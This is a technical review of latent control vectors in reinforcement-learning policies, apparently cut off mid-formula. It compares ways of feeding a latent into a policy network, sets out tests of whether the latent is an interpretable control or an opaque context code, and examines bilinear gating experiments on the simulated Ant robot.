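# Latent control variables in reinforcement-learning policies: testing whether they are interpretable controls or opaque context codes

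## What a latent control variable is, and two accounts of what it does

A latent control variable is a learned vector, or list of numbers, that a trained controller takes as input alongside its observations. Depending on the vector's values, the controller may walk a robot north or east, make it jump, or shorten its steps for ice. Reinforcement-learning researchers have used such vectors since at least 2018 because they let one network cover many tasks. It is less clear whether a person can use the vector too. A person may be able to interpret its numbers and adjust them one at a time, or the numbers may be a code that only the network trained with them can use.

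Reinforcement learning is the study of agents that learn by trial and error. At every step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and takes an action. The environment then changes, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the result. OpenAI's introductory *Part 1* distinguishes the complete state from an observation, which may omit information, and notes that the field often uses the symbol s for both. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions. It is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the return, which is the total reward over an episode. Many algorithms also train a second network, the critic, to estimate how much future reward follows from a given action in a given state. The policy is then called the actor, and it improves using the critic's feedback. *Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement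 Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes this arrangement as the basis of many deep reinforcement-learning methods.

The Ant, a standard test robot, is a simulated four-legged machine that is 75 cm tall and weighs under a kilogram. Its official documentation, Farama Foundation's *Ant*, describes a torso and four legs joined by eight hinges. An action is eight numbers between −1 and 1, one torque per hinge. The core of the state is 27 numbers: the height and tilt of the torso, the joint angles, and how fast the torso and joints are moving. In its stock form, the Ant has one task, which is to move fast along a fixed axis. The reward grows with speed along that axis, with a bonus for staying upright and deductions for large torques and hard contacts.

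A policy that depends only on those 27 numbers cannot walk north or east as an operator chooses, because none of them encodes the operator's command. The policy needs another input, the latent z, and researchers write the result as π(a | s, z), the probability of action a given state s and latent z. With z fixed, this is an ordinary policy, and varying z gives a family of policies that share one set of weights. The reward also has to change. In *Unified Policy–Value Decomposition for Rapid Adaptation*, Capone, Falorsi and colleagues (2026) reward progress along the commanded direction and subtract a small penalty for sideways drift.

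### Where latents come from

For the walking Ant, the obvious source of the latent is the commanded direction. *Bilinear gating of motor primitives* (Capone, Falorsi and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper, writes the direction as two numbers, cos θ and sin θ, and multiplies them by a learned matrix to get a vector whose entries weight a handful of component policies. A person knows what went into this latent, but that doesn't tell them what any single entry will stand for, because training sets the matrix along with everything else.

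When a latent describes something nobody can set, such as the friction of a floor, it has to be inferred from experience. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) trained a four-legged robot in simulation, where 17 numbers describing friction, payload, motor strength and similar properties are known. An encoder compresses them into a latent of eight numbers. The 17 numbers aren't available on the real robot, so a second network estimates the latent from the last half second of states and actions. The idea is that a leg moves differently on sand than on concrete under the same command, so its movement carries information about the ground. The estimate updates ten times a second, while the policy acts a hundred times a second.

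Some latents have no meaning before training. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) draw a skill number at random from a fixed, uniform prior at the start of each episode and keep it until the end. A discriminator network predicts the skill from the states the robot visits, and the policy's reward rises with the probability the discriminator assigns to the correct skill. Training therefore favours skills that can be told apart, whatever behaviours those turn out to be. On the Ant, this produced jumps and many curved walks but no straight ones, so an operator could not have chosen a skill number to make it walk due east.

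The newest route treats the latent as a prompt. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, pretrain a policy for a humanoid robot together with a network B that maps any state to a vector. Afterwards the latent follows from a formula, with no retraining:

- for a target pose s_g, it is B(s_g);
- for a reward function r, it is the average of r(s)·B(s) over a sample of stored states;
- for a motion to imitate, it is the sum of B over the next few frames, recomputed as the motion goes on.

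To make the Ant walk east, one would write a reward for eastward speed, score many stored states with it, and average. The method grew out of *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025), and *CrossBFM* (2026) extends the same three kinds of prompt to new robot bodies.

### Control interface or context code

Capone and colleagues describe their vector as "a structured control interface rather than an opaque latent code", a phrase that names both accounts. On the interface account, the parts of the latent have readable meanings, and changing one has a predictable effect on one aspect of behaviour. On the context-code account, the latent as a whole selects the right behaviour, but a small change to one part does not produce a small, predictable adjustment to that behaviour.

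A context code can work as intended without being an interpretable control. Kumar and colleagues say that their latent need not be correct in any "ground truth" sense and only has to lead to the right action, which is enough for a robot crossing sand.

Good performance does not settle which account is right. Multiplying a working policy's latent by any invertible matrix, and applying the inverse matrix just before the layer that receives the latent, leaves the robot's movements and reward unchanged but can change what the individual coefficients mean. A high return therefore gives no reason by itself to expect readable coefficients. If they do appear, something in the design or the training has favoured them.

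Prompts do not fit neatly into either account. Li and colleagues call their latent space explainable and smooth, and an operator can direct the robot through it. But the operator writes a reward or picks a pose, and the formula turns that into a latent, so nobody needs to know what any one coordinate means. On a strict reading, the formula is the interface, and the latent could still be an opaque code.

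The difference matters in practice. Li and colleagues argue that most humanoid controllers lack a unified and explainable interface, which makes it hard for operators to direct the robot or combine its skills. Bauersfeld, Kaufmann and Scaramuzza (2022), in *User-Conditioned Neural Control Policies for Mobile Robotics*, wanted users to be able to cap a racing drone's thrust in flight, which classical controllers allow and most learned ones do not. Someone who adjusts such a control has to know whether it changes anything else, and whether it still works in a steep bank. Someone who only wants to check an agent needs a reliable readout of what it is pursuing, but doesn't need to be able to steer with it. If the readout has no connection to what drives the behaviour, though, it may keep indicating one direction while the robot walks in another.

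### Properties that a test can check

"Control interface" bundles several claims together. Taken apart, for the Ant, they look like this.

| Property | What it means for the walking Ant | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | A small model recovers the commanded direction from z | Accuracy on fresh episodes is no better than chance |
| Causal | Setting z by hand changes where the robot walks | The heading stays the same |
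| Selective | A change meant for heading leaves speed and balance alone | The robot turns, but also slows or stumbles |
| Graded | A small change in z gives a small turn | The heading jumps between a few fixed values |
| Additive | Two changes made together have the sum of their separate effects | The combination does something neither change does alone |
| Stable across states | The same change works at rest, in mid-stride and after a push | The effect depends on where the legs are |
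| Valid outside the training range | Settings beyond those in training continue the trend | The effect stalls or reverses, or the robot falls |

The top two rows do little to distinguish the two accounts, and most of the disagreement is about the other five. A working context code is normally decodable, because it marks which case applies. It is also causal, because replacing the code for ice with the code for concrete changes the gait.

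Disentanglement is a stricter form of selectivity. *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* (2020) defines it as a match between parts of the latent and factors of the world, in which each part depends only on its own factor. A latent can be selective without being disentangled. For example, if heading depends on the angle of the whole vector, rotating the vector controls heading cleanly even though no single coefficient represents it. Capone and colleagues report roughly this for their gating vector.

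All of these properties come in degrees, and having one is weak evidence for the next. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*, give a clear case from a robot-arm policy built on a vision-language model. They looked inside the network for task progress, the fraction of the job still to do, and they distinguish three strengths of claim:

- weak decodability: a linear probe recovers the quantity on new data of the same kind;
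- strong decodability: the same probe stays right when the experimenter alters the input on which the quantity depends;
- steerability: pushing the network's activations along the probe's direction makes the policy act as if the quantity had changed.

The probe passed the weak test with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be perfect). But when the researchers swapped the object named in the instruction, a pear for an apple, its output hardly changed, apparently because it depended on the image and not the instruction. Retraining on swapped instructions at a deeper layer fixed this but reduced the R² to 0.33. Steering by an amount equivalent to a fifth of the task had no visible effect on the progress that probes recovered from later layers, and the resulting actions did not resemble those from later in the demonstration. The R² of 0.95 was therefore not evidence that the signal could be used to control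 the policy. The steering test covered only one direction, injected at one layer, in five demonstrations, so progress may still matter to the policy in some other form. The signal was also internal to the policy, not a latent supplied by a designer.

Steering can also succeed without decodability. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026), a study of medical language models, cites work that found this.

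### Three kinds of test

A decoding test trains a probe, a small model, to predict a known quantity such as the commanded direction from the latent, and scores it on held-out episodes. A good score shows that the quantity can be decoded from the latent, not that the policy uses it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) intervened on groups of features in a language model, compared them with random groups, and concluded that many features a probe relies on are mainly readouts and do not drive behaviour. The test is even weaker for the Ant. If the latent is a linear transformation of cos θ and sin θ, a linear probe can undo it unless the matrix has collapsed the two numbers into one, so success shows only that the layer kept its input. Decoding is more informative when the latent had to be inferred, as with friction, or when nobody gave it a meaning in advance.

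A manipulation test freezes the network, sets the latent by hand and measures what the robot does. It is the only one of the tests that can check the remaining six properties directly, though a single experiment seldom covers them all. Sweeping one coefficient through many values shows whether the effect is graded. Moving two coefficients together checks additivity, repeating the sweep from different starting states checks stability, and extending it past the trained values checks the range. Checking selectivity requires measuring things that were not supposed to change. *Weakly-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Controllable Behavior* is an early example. With the robot arm and the object always starting in the same place, the researchers swept a grid of latent goals and found that each latent dimension moved the object along its own axis, X or Y. The result is clear but not very surprising,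 because people had labelled those factors beforehand and the training reward measured distance in that same latent space. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires an edit's effect to be distinguishable from the effects of no edit, a random edit and an edit aimed at the wrong target. Without these comparisons, a researcher can't tell whether a robot that veers off after a change to its latent is only reacting to an unfamiliar input.

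A controlled comparison trains a second policy on the same signal by appending the signal to the state vector and feeding the combined vector to an ordinary network, then measures both policies the same way. It can't establish any of the seven properties on its own, but it can show whether they result from a special design. An ordinary network may do better than expected. When Bauersfeld and colleagues gave their drone policy the thrust limit as an ordinary input, the drone still raced at a wide range of settings, though it flew somewhat slower laps than the best alternative and crashed at the lowest limit.

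## What theory says about each way of feeding a latent into a policy

Some policy networks append the latent to the state vector, as Bauersfeld and colleagues did with their thrust limit. Others multiply internal features, component policies or whole weight matrices by numbers computed from the latent. For each design, algebra alone shows how the action changes when someone doubles the latent or makes two changes to it at once. Algebra cannot show what a single coefficient will come to mean. For the bilinear policy, it shows that the robot's behaviour does not determine that meaning.

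### Four formulas

In the table, x stands for features the network computes from the state s, and ⊙ for entrywise multiplication. The vector μ is the action before a squashing function, usually tanh, limits each torque to between −1 and 1.

| Design | Formula | What the latent z sets |
|---|---|---|
| Concatenation | h = Ax + Bz + b | An offset for each unit |
| Feature-wise scaling and shifting (FiLM) | h = γ(z) ⊙ x + β(z) | A gain and an offset for each feature |
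| Bilinear policy | μ(s, z) = Σ G_k(z) Y_k(s), summed over k | The strength of each component policy |
| Hypernetwork | μ(s, z) = g(s; θ), with θ = f(z) | Some or all of the policy's weights |

For the Ant, each component policy Y_k outputs eight numbers, one per hinge, and G_k is a single number that scales all eight.

At a single layer, the designs are versions of one expression. Jayakumar, Czarnecki and colleagues (2020), in *Multiplicative Interactions and Where to Find Them*, combine x and z as

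zᵀWx + zᵀU + Vx + b,

where W is a three-dimensional array with one weight for every combination of a latent coordinate, a feature and an output. Regrouping gives (zᵀW + V)x + (zᵀU + b). This is an ordinary layer whose weight matrix and bias both depend on z, which is what a simple hypernetwork produces. Keeping only the diagonal of the generated matrix gives gating or FiLM, and deleting W gives concatenation. The bilinear policy fits the pattern when its components all read the same features x(s) through matrices V_k of their own. Then μ = (Σ G_k(z) V_k) x(s), and the latent chooses the weights of the output layer.

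*Gated networks* (2015) calls a model bilinear if holding one input fixed makes the output linear in the other. The bilinear policy meets this definition for the coefficients G and the component outputs Y. However, it is not linear in the state, because each Y_k is a neural network, and it is linear in z only if G is linear in z.

Where the multiplication happens also matters. Jayakumar and colleagues multiply in the last layer of their reinforcement-learning agents. *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes agents that mostly multiply in the first layer, so the product passes through a nonlinearity and further layers. The paper also reports trying a sigmoid gate, whose output lies between 0 and 1, so the gate can weaken a feature but not reverse its sign.

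### Concatenation only shifts the biases

Suppose a layer multiplies the joined vector [x; z] by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. Some columns of W meet x and the rest meet z, so W splits into two blocks, A and B:

W[x; z] + b = Ax + (Bz + b).

The bracket contains no x, so for any fixed latent this is an ordinary layer with weights A and bias Bz + b, and changing the latent changes only the bias. Sitzmann, Chan and colleagues (2020) give this derivation in *MetaSDF* for networks that represent three-dimensional shapes, and conclude that concatenation is a special case of a hypernetwork, one that outputs only biases. Galanti and Wolf (2020), in *On the Modularity of Hypernetworks*, make the same observation and add that concatenation cannot imitate a hypernetwork in general.

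A shifted bias can still do a lot. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise, so the bias decides in which states a unit switches on. As long as the same units stay on, the whole network is linear, and the action is

μ = Ps + Qz + r,

with fixed P, Q and r. Moving the latent by Δz then adds QΔz to the action. The added torques are the same wherever the legs are, and the policy's response to the state, P, does not change. Within one such region, then, a concatenated latent is additive and stable across states, two of the properties that a control interface should have, but it cannot turn the response to the state up or down. That takes a border crossing, where some units switch on or off, and training places the borders.

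### What a ReLU network cannot represent exactly

In some tasks, the context strengthens, weakens or reverses the correct response. *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (Benad, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated robots whose motors may run backwards. A hidden context c, equal to 1 or −1, multiplies every action before it takes effect, so the best policy often has to reverse the sign of its actions when c changes sign. In the simplest case, the correct output is the product c·s, where s is the state.

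They prove that no finite ReLU network with concatenated context can equal the product c·s when s and c both vary continuously. The network's output is piecewise linear in s and c together, with finitely many flat pieces. On each piece, the response to s does not change with c, so the mixed derivative ∂²μ/∂s∂c is zero. For c·s, this derivative is 1 everywhere. The two functions therefore cannot agree on any region where both variables vary.

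A hypernetwork has no such difficulty. Let the policy compute the features max(0, s) and max(0, −s), and let the hypernetwork multiply the first by c and the second by −c. Their sum is

c·max(0, s) − c·max(0, −s) = c·s.

Benad and colleagues extend the result to contexts that mix or rescale many features at once, and to the narrow two-layer module they use, as long as the module is at least two units wide.

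Jayakumar and colleagues had already proved a more general version. Replacing every linear layer of a ReLU network with a multiplicative one strictly enlarges the set of functions it can represent exactly. Their example of an added function is x², which a multiplicative layer can compute when the context equals the input. The printed proof incorrectly assumes that the output has a kink wherever a hidden unit switches. Kinks can cancel, as they do in max(0, x) − max(0, −x) = x. The conclusion still holds because a ReLU network's output has finitely many straight pieces, which cannot form a parabola.

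All of this concerns exact equality. An ordinary network with enough hidden units can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired over a bounded range, as Jayakumar and colleagues point out, and a product is not expensive to approximate. It can be written as

c·s = ¼[(s + c)² − (s − c)²].

Replacing each square with ten straight segments between −2 and 2 takes about twenty ReLU units and keeps the error within 0.01 for all s and c between −1 and 1. The number of units needed grows with the number of inputs. Jayakumar and colleagues measured how many parameters a network needs to reach a fixed accuracy. On gating and dot products, the number appeared to grow exponentially with input size for ordinary networks but grew quadratically for multiplicative ones. Ordinary networks did better on plain sums. The piecewise-linear argument does not apply to networks with smooth units such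 as tanh.

### A worked example with two training contexts

Benad and colleagues' theorem needs a context that varies continuously. If c only ever takes the values 1 and −1, and the state stays between −1 and 1, a small concatenation network gets the product exactly right:

μ(s, c) = ½(|s + c| − |s − c|).

An absolute value is the sum of two ReLU units, so four units are enough. At c = 1, both s + 1 and 1 − s are non-negative, and the formula gives ½[(s + 1) − (1 − s)] = s. At c = −1, the two terms swap and the result is −s. For other contexts, the network's output can differ from the product.

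| Context c | Network's output, for s from −1 to 1 | True product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | s | s |
| −1 | −s | −s |
| 0.5 | s, held between −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5s |
| 2 | s | 2s |

For positive c, the network is a limiter that passes the state through unchanged up to c and holds the output at c beyond that. An operator who thought c was a multiplier and set it to 2 would see no change. Setting it to 0.5 would shrink large actions but leave small ones unchanged. Tests confined to the two training contexts could not have revealed this, because the limiter and the multiplier are the same function there. A perfect fit to those contexts is therefore no evidence about what scaling the latent will do.

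Training on more contexts only moves the problem to more extreme values of c. The twenty-unit approximation is accurate for every c between −1 and 1, but its output is exactly 1.8s for every c from 3 upwards. Any ReLU network with concatenated context has a similar limit. It is made of finitely many linear pieces, each with a fixed slope in the state, so the latent can only increase the output's slope up to a fixed maximum.

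The exact fit at two contexts is also an example of a general construction. When states are bounded, a large enough negative bias keeps a unit off in every state, so a concatenation network can hold a separate group of units for each of finitely many contexts and turn on only the group it needs. The required width grows with the number of contexts. The latent in such a network would literally be a context code, because it would select a case and the values between cases would have no intended meaning.

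A context code may even benefit from a flat response. Benad and colleagues accept that concatenation can approximate a sign flip, but argue that it uses parameters less efficiently and is more fragile when the policy must infer the context, because a small error near a border between pieces can change the action greatly. In this example, however, the limiter is less fragile than an exact multiplier near the trained values. If the true context is 1 and the estimate is 0.9, the multiplier outputs 0.9s, while the limiter still outputs s for every state between −0.9 and 0.9, and its error is never larger than the multiplier's. Which effect is larger in a trained policy depends on where training has put the borders.

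### How large each network has to be

Galanti and Wolf compared how large a network each design needs. Suppose the state has m₁ numbers and the context m₂, and the target can be any function whose values and slopes stay within fixed bounds. If a hypernetwork supplies the weights, the network that processes the state needs on the order of ε^(−m₁) parameters to get within ε of the target. If that network instead receives a fixed-length context embedding by concatenation, it needs at least on the order of ε^(−(m₁+m₂)). With one state number, one context number and an error of 0.01, that is 100 parameters against at least 10,000, up to constant factors. A longer embedding can reduce the number needed with concatenation, but not below the order of ε^(−min(m₁+m₂, 2m₁)).

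These counts leave out the hypernetwork itself, which can be as large as needed. A further theorem counts all the parameters, and the hypernetwork still comes out smaller, with a total on the order of ε^(−m₁) + ε^(−m₂). This theorem also assumes that the right weights for each context are a linear function of a small, fixed number of smooth features of that context, meaning that the tasks differ in only a few ways. That is plausible for a robot that only changes direction, but the architecture does not guarantee it.

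The lower bounds for concatenation also rest on technical assumptions, including that the embedding network has bounded sensitivity to its input and that each target has a unique best approximation. Galanti and Wolf warn that gradient descent may not find a compact solution even if one exists. Their experiments on synthetic targets, formed as the dot product of x with a function of the context, were encouraging. Hypernetworks had lower error than concatenation once the context-processing networks had at least three layers, and extra layers did not help concatenation.

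The exponents describe the worst case. For the Ant, with 27 state numbers, two context numbers and an error of 0.1, the bounds come to about 10²⁷ and 10²⁹ parameters. Working policies are at least twenty orders of magnitude smaller, so a walking policy must be far easier to approximate than the hardest function the theorem covers. The bounds cannot predict which design will walk better or whether people can interpret the latent.

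### What the bilinear form guarantees

The bilinear policy does guarantee something about control. Write its coefficients as a vector G. At a fixed state, multiplying every coefficient by α gives

μ(s, αG) = Σ αG_k Y_k(s) = α μ(s, G),

so doubling G doubles the action before squashing. Adding ΔG changes μ by Σ ΔG_k Y_k(s), whatever G was beforehand, so two changes made together have the sum of their separate effects. Both facts hold for any weights, even untrained ones, and for any setting of G, however far outside the training range. Concatenation offers nothing comparable beyond the borders of a single piece.

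The structure also makes the policy easier to analyse. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) notes that the output of any bilinear layer is a sum of pairwise interactions between input features, so an analyst can study each pair separately and add up the results. In a bilinear policy, coefficient k contributes G_k Y_k(s) in state s, regardless of the other coefficients.

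FiLM gives the same guarantees if it scales the last hidden layer and the design has no offsets, because each hidden feature then acts as a component policy. Hypernetworks don't give these guarantees in general. For example, if a hypernetwork doubles all the weights in three successive ReLU layers without biases, the output grows eightfold.

The guarantees are narrower than they may sound, for several reasons:

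- **Squashing.** Suppose μ is 0.5 at one hinge and 2 at another. After tanh, the torques are 0.46 and 0.96. Doubling G raises them to 0.76 and just under 1, a gain of 65% at the first hinge and 4% at the second. The balance between the hinges changes, and with it possibly the gait.
- **The route from z to G.** If a neural network computes G from z, doubling z need not double G. If G comes out of a softmax, whose outputs always add up to 1, no value of z can double it, and an operator would have to override G directly.
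- **The state.** The effect of a coefficient is Y_k(s), which changes with the position of the legs. The same adjustment may add torque to a hinge in one part of the stride and remove it in another.
- **Time.** Additivity holds for one action in one state. A changed action leads to a different next state, and from there the component policies produce different torques. Twice the torque need not mean twice the speed, and it may mean a fall.

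A very simple gate can also restrict the policy more than its designer intended. Suppose G is just a learned matrix times (cos θ, sin θ), where θ is the commanded direction. Collecting terms gives

μ(s, θ) = cos θ · E(s) + sin θ · N(s),

where E and N are fixed mixtures of the component policies. However many components there are, the policy has only two patterns of torque to work with in each state. West is also the exact negative of east. In any given state, the torques for the two directions cancel, which leaves no room for a part that both need, such as holding up the body. A constant coefficient removes this restriction, and so can a nonlinear gate.

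### Why single coefficients have no privileged meaning

The bilinear form guarantees what happens when someone changes a coefficient by a given amount, but it does not determine what that coefficient stands for. Stack the component policies as the rows of a matrix Y(s), so that μ, written as a row, is GᵀY. Take any invertible matrix M, replace G with MG, and replace Y with (Mᵀ)⁻¹Y. The new policy outputs

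(MG)ᵀ(Mᵀ)⁻¹Y = GᵀMᵀ(Mᵀ)⁻¹Y = GᵀY,

which is the old action in every state and for every command.

An example with two components shows how this changes what the coefficients mean. Suppose Y₁ pushes the robot east and Y₂ pushes it north. We can replace the coefficients G₁ and G₂ with G₁ + G₂ and G₁ − G₂, and the components with ½(Y₁ + Y₂) and ½(Y₁ − Y₂). The weighted sum is still G₁Y₁ + G₂Y₂, so the robot moves exactly as before, but the first coefficient now controls a push to the north-east instead of the east.

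Moving the whole vector from its value for east to its value for north has the same effect in both versions, and the number of independent components is the same.

Single coefficients have a meaning only if something else fixes the axes. A penalty on the squared size of G and Y partly fixes them, leaving only rotations and reflections free because these preserve length. Requiring the coefficients to be non-negative rules out many changes of axes, because a difference such as G₁ − G₂ can fall below zero, but it may still leave some freedom if the coefficients never come near zero. A designer can also fix the axes by training each component separately on its own task or by supplying labels.

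*Generalizing to New Physical Systems via Context-Informed Dynamics Model* (Kirchmeyer, Yin and colleagues, 2022) shows how labels can settle the question, although it studies models of physical systems, not policies. Its hypernetwork computes a model's weights as θ + Wξ, where all systems share θ and W, and ξ is a short context vector learned for each system. For a predator–prey system with two varying parameters, the learned contexts matched the true parameters one to one through a linear map, so each context coordinate could be a blend of both parameters. The best-performing variant has a sparsity penalty, but the penalty cannot separate the two parameters because it depends on the lengths of the rows of W, which stay the same when ξ is rotated.

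Kirchmeyer and colleagues determined the map using the true parameters of the nine training systems, then estimated the parameters of 2,601 new systems with an average error of 0.59%. They also prove that recovery is exact if the systems, the model and the hypernetwork are all linear, the context has as many numbers as there are varying parameters, and the parameters are known for a representative set of systems. For nonlinear systems and models, they prove exact recovery only for contexts close to zero, which is consistent with the larger errors they found for systems unlike those in training.

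### Policies that take a direction and a distance

The designs above differ in how the latent meets the state. A separate question is what the latent has to contain, and for policies that pursue a goal there is a partial answer. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Conditioned Policies via Compositional Subgoal Scoring for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, replace the coordinates of the goal with a direction and a magnitude. Their critic includes an encoder ψ, trained so that distances between encodings reflect how readily the agent gets from one place to another. At each step, the method computes

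v = ψ(goal) − ψ(current position), r = ‖v‖, d = v/r,

and the policy receives the state, the direction d and the distance r. In a maze, d can point along the route to the goal when the raw coordinates would point through a wall.

The supporting theorem comes from optimal control. Let D(s, g) be the lowest total cost of getting from state s to goal g, and let f(s, a) be the rate at which the state changes under action a. The best action minimises

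cost(s, a) + ∇D(s, g)·f(s, a),

where ∇D is the gradient of D with respect to the state. The minimum is zero, which means that under the best action the remaining cost falls exactly as fast as the agent pays it. The goal enters this expression only through ∇D. If two goals have the same gradient in the current state, they call for the same action.

With two more assumptions, the action has a formula. The dynamics must be linear in the action, f = f₀(s) + B(s)a, and the cost must be quadratic in it, c₀(s) + ½aᵀR(s)a, with R positive definite. Then the best action is

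a = −R(s)⁻¹B(s)ᵀ∇D(s, g).

The direction of the gradient sets the direction of the action, and its length sets the size. This is a bilinear policy in which the entries of the gradient are the coefficients and the columns of −R⁻¹Bᵀ are the component policies. Here each coefficient has its own meaning, because it measures how the remaining cost changes along one state variable. But the coefficients depend on the state as well as the goal, so nobody could set them once and keep them fixed.

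The theorem assumes deterministic, suitably smooth dynamics, a cost that is never negative, and a D that is differentiable everywhere except at the goal. Swaminathan and colleagues note that differentiability fails at places such as the corners of walls, and they outline an extension that covers almost all points along an optimal path. The formula also ignores limits on the action. The Ant meets these conditions only loosely, because it has torque limits and its feet strike the ground. Swaminathan and colleagues call the gradient the "minimal" sufficient information about the goal, which is too strong, because the formula uses only Bᵀ∇D. For the Ant, that is eight numbers, one per torque, however many variables the state has.

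The network's input also differs from the quantities in the theorem. The magnitude in the theorem is the length of the gradient, but the network receives r, a learned distance. If cost is straight-line distance across open floor, the gradient has length 1 everywhere, while r shrinks as the robot approaches the goal. The encoder also receives only the coordinates that define the goal, such as position, whereas ∇D covers joint angles and speeds too. The theorem therefore motivates this input but doesn't prove that it is enough.

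The policy loses little by receiving d and r. Together they determine v, and the state includes the current position, so in principle the policy can recover the encoded goal. The two inputs also present this information in a more convenient form. Because the policy receives them by concatenation, the action need not grow in proportion to r. The individual coordinates of d are as arbitrary as the coefficients of a bilinear policy, because training compares encodings by distance, and rotating the whole learned space changes no distances.

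The theory also predicts that a direction input should fail when the gradient points mostly along state variables that the action cannot directly influence. Swaminathan and colleagues first linked this to poor results on a task in which the Ant has to move a ball, where they said the learned gradient seldom pointed towards real progress. In their follow-up, *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues, 2026), the policy still received a direction, but the agent collected data by heading for the final goal instead of intermediate waypoints. It then performed almost as well as a policy that receives raw coordinates, so the earlier poor results came mainly from how the agent collected its data.

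The follow-up reports higher final success than raw coordinates on seven of nine tasks. It also concludes from controlled maze experiments that the supplied direction causally influences what the policy does. Causal influence is weaker than graded control, because it does not imply that turning d by ten degrees would turn the robot's path by a similar amount.

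## One experiment with all three tests, a gating vector for a walking robot

Capone and colleagues applied all three kinds of test to one latent, the vector that steers their walking Ant. They looked for the commanded direction in the vector, set the vector by hand and measured how the robot moved, and trained ordinary networks for comparison. They described the design in March 2026 and extended the experiments in June, in the companion paper on motor primitives. The robot walks roughly in the direction the vector specifies. It is harder to say whether that makes the vector a control interface, because several of the results follow from how they wired the network, and some would hold with random weights.

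The design is inspired by some neurons in the cortex that receive goal signals on one set of branches and sensory signals on another. These neurons fire in bursts when both signals arrive together, which roughly multiplies the two. In recordings from three macaques, Capone and colleagues found that the share of spikes in bursts distinguished reach directions better than the overall firing rate did. This is evidence about motor cortex, not about whether a person can read the robot's coefficients.

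### How the agent is built and trained

The agent is a bilinear policy whose gate is just a learned matrix W applied to the commanded direction, c = (cos θ, sin θ):

G = Wc.

The policy and the critic use the same coefficients:

action = tanh(Σ G_k Y_k(s)), Q(s, a, G) = Σ G_k ψ_k(s, a),

where each ψ_k is a learned function of state and action. Capone and colleagues left out a bias term on purpose, so that G = 0 is a neutral setting with zero average torque, from which the agent can start to adapt.

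They trained everything together with Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that rewards a policy for staying somewhat random as well as for its return. The eight training directions were 45° apart. The June paper contains two accounts of the schedule, one in which the direction is drawn at the start of each episode and one in which it changes every 100 steps. The reward at each step was

r = Δx cos θ + Δy sin θ − 0.1 |Δx sin θ − Δy cos θ|.

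The last term penalizes sideways drift. Capone and colleagues describe Δx and Δy as movement per step, but their results only make sense if these are speeds. The Farama Foundation's standard Ant environment also uses speed, dividing displacement by the 0.05 seconds between actions. If Δx and Δy are speeds, a robot walking 10° off course at 3.5 m/s earns about 3.4 per step.

The critic's form comes from successor features, a method for reusing what an agent has learned when only the reward changes. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, the value of a fixed policy is a weighted sum with the same weights, as *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (2025) explains. Without the drift penalty, the Ant's reward is such a sum, with weights cos θ and sin θ. But the Ant's policy changes with θ, so the value need not be linear in those weights.

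Because there is no bias, reversing the command flips the sign of every coefficient, so for the same state and action the critic's value for west is the negative of its value for east. An Ant standing still can earn a good return in either direction, but this critic cannot represent that. It may still rank actions well, because a push that helps with one command usually hurts with the opposite one, and the policy learns from how the critic's estimate changes with the action.

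### Sharing the coefficients costs no reward

The best-supported claim in the two papers is about the policy and critic sharing a gate. Capone and colleagues found that agents with one shared gate performed essentially the same as agents with a separate gate for each. In the agents with separate gates, the two vectors became more correlated as training went on and reward rose, although the design does not require this.

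They claim a structural benefit rather than a higher reward. When the task changes, only the few numbers in G have to change, which updates the value estimate and the behaviour together. Methods based on successor features normally need a second step to turn new values into a new policy. Removing this step did not hurt performance in their experiments, which is a fair test of the claim.

Each half of the design has precedents. *Bi-linear Value Networks for Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning* (2022) wrote a critic as a dot product of two vectors, one computed from the state and action and the other from the state and goal. *PaCo* (2022) gave each task a short vector that mixes several sets of network weights, and used the same vector for the policy and the critic. Capone and colleagues believe theirs is the first actor-critic in which the actor reuses the critic's G exactly. *PaCo* is similar,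 but it mixes weights instead of actions, and both the policy's and the critic's errors train its vector.

However, sharing does not give individual coefficients a meaning. As with a bilinear policy, a change of basis leaves the behaviour intact, as long as both Y and ψ compensate for it.

### Sixteen directions, eight of them new

After training, Capone and colleagues froze the network and commanded the robot to walk in 16 directions, including 8 that the network had never trained on. The reward averaged 3.4 ± 0.4 per step across directions and episodes, with only a limited drop for the new directions.

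The linear map explains part of this, because it leaves the policy only two patterns of torque to mix in each state. For a command halfway between two trained directions, say 22.5°, the torques before tanh are

μ(s, 22.5°) = 1.08 × the average of μ(s, 0°) and μ(s, 45°).

The factor 1.08 is 1/cos 22.5°. This equation holds in every state and for any weights, so the network does not have to interpret an unfamiliar command.

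The algebra does not guarantee that a robot driven by such a blend will stay upright and travel along the new heading. The Ant could have stumbled between the trained directions or drifted towards the nearest one. Instead, mixtures of the two torque patterns learned in training make it walk in all 16 directions. This is surprising because the Ant has to hold itself up whichever way it walks, yet the design forces opposite commands to produce opposite torques in the same state.

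Capone and colleagues attribute the transfer partly to the regular geometry of the training directions, which all lie on a circle, and they do not present it as general-purpose. They leave open whether it would extend to goals that require different kinds of movement, or to goals that nobody knows how to describe in advance.

### Why the direction is readable before training

The June paper also presents the layout of G as a finding. The coefficients encode direction in a structured way, and G traces a smooth ellipse as the command goes round the circle. Both facts follow from the formula. Each coefficient is

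G_k = w_k1 cos θ + w_k2 sin θ = a_k cos(θ − φ_k),

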